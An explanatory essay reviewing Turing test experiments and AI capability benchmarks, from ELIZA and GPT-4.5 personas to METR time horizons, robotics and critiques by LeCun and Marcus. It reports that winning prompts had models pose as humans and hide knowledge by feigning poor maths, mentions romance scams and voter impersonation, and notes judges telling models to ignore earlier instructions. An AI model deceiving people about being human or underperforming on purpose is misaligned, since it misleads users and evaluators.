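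Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an ordinary judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on how well AI can imitate particular individuals, distinguishes this forecast from the test's pass mark. A machine that fooled three in ten judges would have fulfilled the forecast, even though most judges could still identify it.

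### From ELIZA to GPT-4

ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, played a psychotherapist by finding patterns in what people typed and filling in stock replies. For many years afterwards, chatbots competed for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which they tried to fool expert judges. The organisers gave out smaller prizes every year, but the contest ended in 2020 without anyone winning the grand prize for convincingly passing as human.

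In 2023 more than 1.5 million people played Human or Not, an online game in which they chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a language model and then guessed which it was. They guessed correctly in 68% of all games, but in games against a bot they mistook it for a human about 40% of the time. The conditions favoured the bots. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, note that each turn lasted at most 20 seconds, too short for a complicated question, and that players were trying to show they were human while they judged their partner.

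The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran their own public two-party test with a five-minute limit and separate roles for judges and witnesses. They tried OpenAI's GPT-4 with many prompts, the written instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 6% of games with the worst prompt and 49.7% with the best. The worst prompt had only 18 games and the best had 855, because the software gave more games to prompts that were doing well. Even so, the same model could come across as an obvious machine or a fairly convincing person depending on its prompt.

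The winning prompt instructed GPT-4 to act young and sassy, spell badly, type mostly in lower case, be poor at maths and readily admit ignorance. Prompts that asked for more spelling mistakes generally did better. ELIZA passed in 22% of games, more often than GPT-3.5 did with any prompt. Real people passed in only 66%, about 16 points more than GPT-4 at its best. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in a more controlled experiment. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, again less often than they took real people for human.

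### More convincing than the human witness

The three-party game is harder for a machine because the judge can compare it directly with a real person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1, GPT-4o and ELIZA. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, later gave a fuller account and added a longer version of the game.

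The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each judge had two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with a machine, and up to five minutes to decide which was the person. Participants spent half their rounds as the judge and half as the person talking to the judge. The typical conversation had only eight messages, none longer than 300 characters.

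Some models were instructed to play a persona, an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang and doesn't know much about the wider world. The others received a plain prompt. The table gives each system's win rate, the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
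| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A win rate near 50% could also mean that the judges weren't trying. The study included ELIZA to check for this. Judges rejected ELIZA in more than three quarters of its games, so they must have been paying some attention, and their failure to tell GPT-4.5 from a human was real.

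Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate halved, even though the researchers still told it that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge, and gave it recent news and the rules of the game. Jones and Bergen conclude that the models could behave like a convincing human but couldn't easily work out for themselves what that required. They don't think the persona makes the pass illegitimate, because every program needs instructions and developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That is a fair reply if the question is whether AI can pass for human, but it is a less convincing reason to credit the model with understanding how people come across, since the researchers supplied part of that understanding.

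Judges can only compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine may fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was unhelpful, and one explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude." The human witnesses also had no coaching, while GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy 19-year-old. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been given the same instruction.

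### Giving judges more time

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute games that nobody could end early. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games, LLaMa-3.1 in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models passed, although GPT-5's lead over its human opponents was barely statistically significant.

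LLaMa is the only language model that played both the short and the long games. Among Prolific judges, its win rate with the persona fell from 65% in the short games to 56% in the long ones. Extra time may help judges a little, but with about 150 games in each group, a nine-point difference could easily be chance.

Other researchers got a very different result in 2025, when they followed Turing's original instructions more closely and set no time limit. GPT-4 Turbo fooled only one participant. It is an older model than GPT-4.5, and in earlier three-party tests, judges had also caught older models more than 90% of the time. The weaker model may therefore explain the result as well as the unlimited time does. Still, the result shows that fluency alone isn't enough for a language model to pass.

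Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish and without a time limit. They expected it to fail because models train on far less Finnish than English, everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language, and in earlier imitation games even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

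Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The judge sent each question to a person and to the model, read the two answers side by side, and made a final choice after at least three questions. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the description of the experiment that human players received and had it write its own instructions, rather than writing a persona for it. They added only a requirement that its answers be about as long as the human's, which removed one clue that might have given it away.

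In the 36 completed games, 17 final judgements were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were too uncertain to count either way. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that judges would beat chance, but the judges didn't. The result also weakens the idea that models need help to work out how to seem human, since the model in these games wrote nearly all of its own role.

Judges were correct in 17 of 36 games, or 47%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of about 32% to 63%. Leaving out the three undecided judges raises the share to 17 of 33, or 52%, with an interval of about 35% to 67%. These results are incompatible with judges identifying the machine 90% of the time, but 36 games are too few to tell whether they do no better than chance or identify it 60% of the time.

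The pass mark makes this worse, because Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which makes a small experiment easier to pass than a large one. With 36 games and no undecided judges, the judges would have needed about 24 correct answers for the model to fail. If judges in general could spot the machine 60% of the time, the model would still have passed an experiment of this size about three times in four.

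The Finnish judges' reasons are more informative than their score. They often took casual language as a sign that a witness was human. One judge asked what advice each witness would give their 10-year-old self and picked the answer with a missing comma and the more colloquial spelling. Judgements based on language were wrong significantly more often than right. Judges did better when they probed the known weaknesses of language models or looked for signs of a real personal history. Wrong assumptions about how AI writes partly misled them, so better advice might have improved their results.

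Specialist judges may ask better questions. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Jones and Bergen also want tests that last for hours, judges who are experts in AI or psychology, and rewards for getting it right. All the experiments described so far used typed text, so they don't show whether a machine could pass on the telephone or on a video call, where a judge could also notice an odd pause or a badly timed smile.

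### Why the scores don't form one trend

The order of these results is probably right: ELIZA at about 22%, the bots of Human or Not at 40%, GPT-4 at 50% and then 54%, and GPT-4.5 at 73%. But the differences between the numbers don't measure how fast AI has improved.

GPT-4o's results show why pass rates from different tests are hard to compare. Judges took it for a human 77% of the time in a two-party test where it had a persona, but only 21% of the time in the three-party experiment, where it had none. The first rate is higher than GPT-4.5's and the second is lower than ELIZA's. The setup may also have affected results in the game Human or Not. In 2023, Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 one of the game's published prompts in their own test, and judges took it for a human in 21% of games, compared with 40% in Human or Not. They ran only 43 games with that prompt, but the gap is large enough to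 suggest that Human or Not's two-minute limit and mixed roles had helped the bots.

Scores from the two formats also mean different things. A score of 50% puts a model level with real people in a three-party test, but in the two-party test of 2023 it put GPT-4 well behind them, since they scored 66%. Later scores can also be lower even though the models are better. GPT-5 did worse in 15-minute games than GPT-4.5 had done in five-minute ones, and no one can say how much of that is due to the model.

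In 2023, judges who knew more about language models were better at spotting them, and practice helped. In the later experiments, Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of age, knowledge of AI or frequent use of chatbots. Judges recruited through Prolific mistook every system for a human more often than undergraduates did, perhaps because the undergraduates could ask questions about the campus that a fellow student could answer. As people read more text by AI, they may get better at recognising it, or they may start to write more like it.

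In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models chatted in mixed groups, and everyone judged whether the others were human. Participants still sometimes mistook models for people, but mistakes made in a group can't be converted into a win rate against one opponent, so the result can't be compared directly with those of one-on-one tests.

In 2023, GPT-4 was worse than real people at passing for human in a two-party game, but by 2025 a prompted model beat real people in the harder three-party game. That is rapid progress in short chats, though nobody can put a reliable yearly rate on it.

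### Could the judge ask about anything?

The argument for treating a pass as evidence of general ability is that the judge can ask about anything. Turing thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor". A judge might ask for a poem, a chess move or a sum, follow up on a weak answer, and then change the subject. A standard benchmark, by contrast, has fixed questions, and a model may have seen the answers in training. A machine would have to know and reason about a great deal to pass as human if a panel of lawyers, doctors and mathematicians could ask it any questions they liked for several days.

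In practice, judges hardly use this freedom. In the five-minute games, they made small talk in 61% of cases and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about human experience were among the least effective, perhaps because language models are trained on many descriptions of things like falling in love or feeling the wind. The judges who did best typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, for example by telling it to ignore all earlier text. It isn't clear whether these tricks worked or whether better judges happened to use them.

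When judges explained their choices, they mentioned the style of the writing most often, followed by how the conversation flowed. They seldom mentioned knowledge or intelligence. So a machine can pass as human in most conversations without anyone finding out whether it can do algebra or read a contract.

Even a more demanding judge would face a second difficulty, because the machine only has to match the human witness. Suppose the judge asks both witnesses to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The person, a psychology student, types "no idea". The machine, playing a 19-year-old, types "lol I dropped maths". The judge has learned nothing about whether the machine can do the proof. The machine has matched a student with no interest in mathematics, and testing whether it can match a good mathematician would require one as the human witness.

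A machine can also fail the test by showing that it knows too much. A witness's ignorance of something was one of the most reliable reasons judges gave for calling it human, so the best prompts told the model to hide what it knew. An assistant that pretended to be bad at maths would be less useful in most jobs, so the test rewards behaviour that an employer would try to remove.

The comparison between GPT-4o and ELIZA is the clearest evidence that a win rate, whether high or low, doesn't show a system's general ability. The two had almost the same win rate, although GPT-4o can translate, summarise a report and write working programs, and ELIZA can do none of these.

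Jones and Bergen accept much of this and describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness, of which intelligence is only one part. But they don't think models win by tricks alone. In a three-party game, the machine has to seem more human than the real person it is up against, and to win more than half of its games it has to do this against most people. Dropping an apostrophe wouldn't be enough if the model couldn't also follow a joke, remember what it had said and answer the question. ELIZA's failures support their view, because it relied on stock replies. Passing therefore requires skill at casual conversation, which some sceptics had thought no machine could have, but it isn't evidence about most other skills.

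A model that can pass for a person in a short chat, even if it is good at nothing else, could do some of the work of people whose jobs consist of brief exchanges with customers. It could also run a romance scam or pose as a voter.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block raised a more fundamental objection in 1981, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of a given length, say an hour, and store them all in a machine. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass the test, but Block thought it would have no intelligence of its own, since the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces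 its answers.

No one could build a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation. Suppose a judge could sensibly type only 1,000 different things at each turn, which is far too few. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the judge typically sent about four messages, so the machine would need about 1,000⁴, or a trillion, replies. In the 15-minute games, the judge typically sent about eleven, which would require 1,000¹¹, or 10³³, replies. That is more than 100,000 times the number of atoms in a human body. Any real machine that holds a long conversation must therefore produce its replies in a way that takes less storage and also works for messages nobody planned for.

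Defenders of the Turing test can use this to reply to Block. If the only machine that could pass without any intelligence couldn't exist, passing is good evidence of intelligence in any machine that could. Block could answer that he was describing what intelligence is, and that an impossible example is enough for that. Both can be right, because passing the test can be good evidence of intelligence without being the same as intelligence.

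Like Searle's Chinese room, Block's machine challenges claims about what goes on inside a machine and doesn't show that machines will fall short at any skill. But it does show how a test can mislead. The machine would fail as soon as the hour was over, because it can only reply from stored conversations. A real model could have a milder form of this problem if it had seen enough small talk to get through eight friendly messages but couldn't handle an afternoon of hard questions. The longer and less predictable the conversation, the less likely it is that a model passed this way, so the 15-minute and Finnish games are better evidence than Human or Not, despite having far fewer players.

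### Imitation in other tasks

Researchers have also run imitation tests on tasks other than conversation. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) covered three language tasks (captioning pictures, associating words and conversation) and three vision tasks (detecting objects, estimating colours and predicting where people look). The researchers collected answers from people and from 26 AI models, then had 1,126 human judges decide, one answer at a time, whether it came from a person or an AI.

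The language results were scored by *imitation detectability*, the average of the share of human answers that judges correctly called human and the share of machine answers they correctly called machine. Perfect judges would score 1 and random ones 0.5. In conversation, the shares were 66% and 47%, which gives a score of about 0.57. The score was also 0.57 for captions, and it was 0.53 for word associations. The judges did only slightly better than chance, although many of the models were much weaker than today's.

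In that experiment, though, judges read finished conversations. When Zhang and colleagues let judges put their own questions to both a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the judges were right every time. They could choose personal topics and press for details, and the model struggled to express human values and emotions. A machine can therefore seem far more human in a finished transcript than it would under questioning. This matters whenever a company publishes an impressive sample of its model's conversation.

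Zhang and colleagues also trained simple programs as judges, and these were much better than people at telling the two kinds of answer apart. The machine's answers still differed from human ones in ways that people overlooked, so fooling human judges doesn't show that a machine answers just as people do.

Their most useful result for the question of general ability is that how well models imitated people had very little to do with their scores on standard performance measures. This makes sense because a person and a machine can both mislabel one photograph in ten but make such different mistakes that the machine is still easy to recognise. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, have since expanded the work to 72,191 tests and 37 AI systems.

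### Persuasion without disguise

Researchers can measure an AI's conversational ability by what it achieves, whether or not anyone mistakes it for a person. In June 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and the University of Oxford reported that AI systems had been more persuasive than human experts.

This is a stronger claim about skill than a win in a Turing test, because the human competitors were experts in persuasion, while the human witnesses in most Turing tests are students or paid volunteers who are only being themselves. An AI also doesn't need to hide its knowledge to persuade someone. It can answer every objection with a relevant fact, which would quickly give it away to a Turing test judge.

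Such a result is evidence against the view that AI will never be better than skilled people at changing minds. But the most persuasive adviser may still give bad advice. Skill at persuasion also doesn't show whether the same system could keep a company's accounts or notice that a patient is getting worse, so researchers have to test those skills directly.

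## Which human skills do AI systems still fail to match, and is something missing?

The leading AI systems of late 2026 can solve research-level mathematics problems that few mathematicians could solve, but none has met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Some critics think such failures occur because language models lack an ingredient of human intelligence, but they disagree about what it is.

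### Mathematics, puzzles and computer use

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. In September 2026 the technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected edition of Tier 4. A rough human comparison comes from 2025, when Epoch AI gave teams of mathematicians and students an easier selection of FrontierMath problems. The average team solved 19% in four and a half hours. Specialists with several weeks would do much better, but hardly anyone specializes in all the fields the problems cover.

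The best model at mathematics isn't necessarily the best at other skills that a program can check. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into an index, with separate versions for different subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 for mathematics but scored 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

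People can solve all of ARC-AGI-3's interactive puzzles. The AI model Astra scored 62.7% on them, and 99.9% when its scaffold preserved its reasoning between moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses the lower score to compare models because it tests them all under the same conditions. The higher score is a fairer comparison with people, who remember why they made their last move. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months, the best models also went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty.

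Models do less well at ordinary office work on a computer. On OSWorld's simple tasks, the best model of 2025 scored 72.6%, about the same as the people the benchmark's designers tested. Longer sequences of work are harder. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Astra, which had nearly finished FrontierMath's hardest tier, scored 41.4%.

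### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% reliability. In January 2026, METR (2026) put this horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A few weeks later, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

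The horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. In spring 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of about three hours. Someone who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time, rather than half the time, is therefore limited to tasks less than a fifth as long.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs tasks that the model often fails to measure it. If the model solves nearly all of the longest tasks, the results show that its horizon is long but give no upper limit, a problem Lee (2026) also describes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The estimate then depends heavily on the shape of the curve that analysts fit beyond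 the last reliable data.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates, whereas METR had timed people on most of the old ones.

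METR says that even an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often take METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. The people METR timed were skilled but new to the project, and someone who already knows the project may be far quicker. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, because a program can check the results.

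This difference shows up inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. These times are based on an employee who already knows the work, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's, but familiarity alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

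### Work that has to satisfy somebody

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is more useful as a starting point than as a description of today's systems.

In more recent tests, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, as an employee would. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Astra and Fable 5.1 did best, each averaging 65% on the scoring guide. Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the employee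 standard.

A score of 65% is partial credit, which can make a model seem closer to replacing a worker than it is. An article that meets two thirds of the requirements may have a sound argument but a chart with the wrong numbers. An editor would still have to check everything, because nobody knows in advance which requirements the article missed.

METR's new judgement tasks gave similar results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

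Workers rated AI much more highly in the study by Mertens and colleagues, which covered 41 models and more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. They judged that 60% of the answers were usable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Usable answers ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study left out the physical part of the job. The models received a written task and returned text, so they didn't have to search a company's files or ask a colleague what the client wanted.

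### Robots in simulation and on the factory floor

RoboDojo tests whether an AI can control a simulated two-arm robot using camera images. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots. In a company video, robots under its control solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap. These results are impressive for a general-purpose model, but mistakes in a simulation do no real damage, and a video of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed.

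According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind tried Gemini Robotics 2.5 on working Mercedes-Benz lines, where it sorted parts with a 96% success rate. At one failure in 25, a robot that handled a part every ten seconds would make a mistake about every four minutes, so somebody would have to stand nearby or check its work later.

Homes are harder for robots to work in than factories, where parts arrive in roughly the same place and come in a limited number of shapes. A robot clearing a kitchen table may have to deal with a wine glass, a sleeping cat and a letter that looks like rubbish. Carers and plumbers need to handle this kind of variety, so AI's high scores in mathematics don't bring machines much closer to doing every human job.

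### Is Moravec's paradox still true?

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that it is comparatively easy to make computers do well at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around. This became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that our senses and movements had improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while abstract reasoning had had very little time to evolve. We don't notice how hard it is to pick up a spoon because our brains are so good at it.

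AI's current strengths and weaknesses still broadly fit Moravec's paradox, since models have solved nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems while robots make mistakes sorting parts. But some skills are exceptions. Machines are good at recognising objects in photographs and understanding speech, though the paradox predicts that such ancient or largely effortless skills would be hard for them. Judging a philosophical argument is a very recent skill in evolutionary terms, so it should be easy for a machine, but models do it worse than people.

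The difficulty of checking the work explains more of these cases. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and developers strengthen whatever led to success. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of answers. The method is harder to use when nobody can define success precisely, or when success takes years to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. This explanation also fits robots, because a simulation can check automatically whether a robot lifted a cup, while real attempts take time and break things.

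If Moravec's explanation is right, physical skills should be the last that AI matches. If the ease of checking results matters more, robots could become dexterous through practice in simulation while models still struggle to tell a good research idea from a dull one. The jump in RoboDojo scores favours the second explanation, though it was only one jump on one simulated test.

### Do small errors ruin long tasks?

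Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has long argued that language models can't be reliable over long outputs. A model writes its answer one piece at a time, with each piece depending on the ones before. Suppose each piece has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover. The chance that all *n* pieces stay on course is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

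If a model errs on 0.1% of steps, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 steps the chance is about 1 in 22,000, so even a very accurate model would fail at nearly every task that long. In September 2026 LeCun still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every error is permanent and that the risk at each step doesn't depend on the other steps. Agents can often correct themselves. A programming agent runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to about 90%.

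METR's results also contradict the assumption that the errors are independent. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were like a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. So the model's failures depended mostly on the task, and much less on random slips along the way.

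Success also falls more slowly with length than LeCun's formula predicts. If a model succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks and errors occur at a constant rate, it should succeed at about 0.6% of ten-hour tasks (0.6¹⁰). Mertens and colleagues found that success fell by only 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length, which would leave it at about 53%. In around half of the job families they studied, success wasn't clearly lower on longer tasks. This may be partly because a long writing task doesn't always have more steps that depend on each other. A report on ten branches of a shop takes longer than a report on one, but a mistake about the first branch doesn't necessarily affect the other nine.

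METR's software tasks are a harder test, because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step, as LeCun would expect. But even on these tasks, success declines less steeply with length than the formula implies. With a constant error rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32), but for the Mythos preview it was less than a fifth.

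In one counterexample, an engineer at Anthropic asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. The work must have taken far more than 10,000 steps, so it would almost certainly have failed if no error could be repaired. But this is a single demonstration that the company chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often such projects fail.

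LeCun's argument still helps explain what long tasks require. To do a task twice as long with the same chance of success, a model has to halve its rate of uncorrected errors. Models have already done this many times, and the formula sets no limit on further halvings. Researchers could test the argument more directly by making chains of dependent steps of different lengths, with the difficulty of the steps held constant, and comparing agents that are allowed to check their work with agents that are not. If success fell exponentially with length for both, LeCun's argument would also apply to models that check their work.

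### How reliable are models outside their training data?

Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are reliable only on inputs close to their training examples. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a small network that learned to repeat binary numbers. All its examples were even numbers, which end in 0. When it received an odd number, it still put 0 at the end, because it had never had to produce a 1 there. A person would see at once that the rule was to copy the number.

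Today's language models can copy odd numbers, but Marcus thinks the underlying weakness remains. In September 2026 he disputed that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI). If he is right about the weakness, models will keep improving at tasks for which developers can supply examples but keep failing at unusual cases, where doctors and pilots most need good judgement.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence against a strict version of this claim. Fable 5.2's work with robots is another example, because Anthropic says it includes tasks the model wasn't explicitly trained to do. The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model also solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one with little human help, and it can't have copied the answers if nobody knew them.

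Marcus could reply that the methods were in the training data even if the answers weren't. A model writing an operating system, for example, can learn from the published code of many earlier ones. But people also solve new problems with methods they have learned. And since AI companies don't publish everything their models trained on, a critic can always suspect that a success was closer to the training data than it looks, which makes the claim impossible to refute.

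His complaint about reliability is easier to test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, asks each question in its AA-AnalystAgent test five times. Models must find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Its average accuracy per attempt could be as low as 62.5%, if it always fails the remaining questions, or as high as 92.5%, if it fails each only once. In the second case, its wrong answers would be occasional slips, which an accountant may find harder to guard against than a consistent weakness.

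A fair test of Marcus's claim would use new kinds of problems, kept secret until the models had finished training. The same model and people would attempt both familiar and unfamiliar problems of similar difficulty. People also do worse on unfamiliar problems, so his claim would hold only if the model's score fell much further than theirs. He and his opponents should agree beforehand on how large a difference would count.

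### Learning on the job

A new employee may become much more useful over several months of learning on the job. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so its conversations with customers don't change them. Researchers call the missing ability *continual learning*. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy gave its absence as one reason he thought capable agents were about a decade away. The same month, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new long-term memories on their AGI scale.

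Patel compares the problem to teaching the saxophone. A student tries, hears how it sounds and adjusts. If each student instead got only one attempt, after which the teacher wrote notes for the next beginner, nobody would learn to play well, however good the notes were.

Naam cites an estimate that an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. Part of that advantage comes from learning on the job, so a model that matches a freelancer on the first day may still be far behind someone who has done the job for three years.

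But a system can learn without changing its weights. A scaffold can save notes about a customer, a code base or an earlier mistake and show them to the model next time. The 37-point gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much a record can help. The puzzles are short, though. A record of several months' work would be much longer and full of things that no longer matter. Some skills, like the saxophone player's, are hard to put into notes.

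Frequent new models make up for some of this. Developers can train each one on what earlier models got wrong, and every copy benefits, whereas a hospital can't give one surgeon's experience to all the others. This helps with problems many customers share, but it won't teach a model that one client hates pie charts.

The obvious experiment is to put an AI system and several new employees in the same kind of job for six months. The system could keep notes, but its developers couldn't replace or retrain it. In the first and last months, managers would grade everyone's work on comparable new tasks without knowing who had done it. If the system improved about as much as the people did, notes would be an adequate substitute for changing the weights. If it barely improved, Karpathy's objection would hold even if the system started out better than they did.

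### Does AI need a body?

LeCun also argues that text can't teach a machine how the physical world works. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in around two million bytes a second through the eyes. That comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as the largest language models get from text. He thinks machines need a *world model*, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. In late 2025 he left Meta to found a company that builds world models.

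His estimate shows that children get a great deal of information from sources other than text, but not that they need all of it. People who are blind from birth take in almost none of those 10¹⁴ bytes, yet they learn to reason, and some speak several languages or practise law. Because they still have touch, hearing and movement, their example doesn't show that a mind could do without the physical world, but it does show that the amount of visual data children receive is a weak argument that a mind needs it.

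How much a body matters also depends on the skill. Models reached their scores in mathematics without a body, so a body can't be necessary for that. It would be much more surprising if a system could become a good nurse without ever having practised lifting anyone. Skills such as designing a kitchen fall between these cases, because someone can do them at a desk but only with a good sense of how people move and where they bump their elbows.

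Fable 5.2's RoboDojo score is the strongest recent evidence against LeCun on this point. A general-purpose model, built on the same foundation as a chatbot, beat most systems designed for robots, which suggests that developers may not need a completely different kind of AI to control a robot. The result doesn't show that text alone is enough, because the model had camera images and leading models now train on pictures as well as text.

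Household work would make a good final test. Researchers could have a general-purpose model control a robot in a hundred homes it had never seen, and give it the same chores as a hired cleaner. They would count the chores each finished, the things each broke and the times the robot needed human help. If LeCun is right, systems with a purpose-built world model would do far better on this test than language models with cameras.

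### How fast are the gaps closing?

The scores below come from tests where a later model can be compared with an earlier one.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% with the standard scaffold (September 2026) |
| RoboDojo | 27.6% (Fable 5.1) | 64.9% (Fable 5.2) |
| Text-based work tasks of 1.5 hours | 60% (second quarter of 2024) | 70% (third quarter of 2025) |
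| Designing tests for METR | "Clearly below the bar" (a year earlier) | "Borderline above the bar" (November 2026) |

Epoch AI corrected many FrontierMath problems between the two dates, so the scores from those dates aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%. Scores have risen most slowly on the text-based work tasks, which are also the broadest sample of ordinary jobs.

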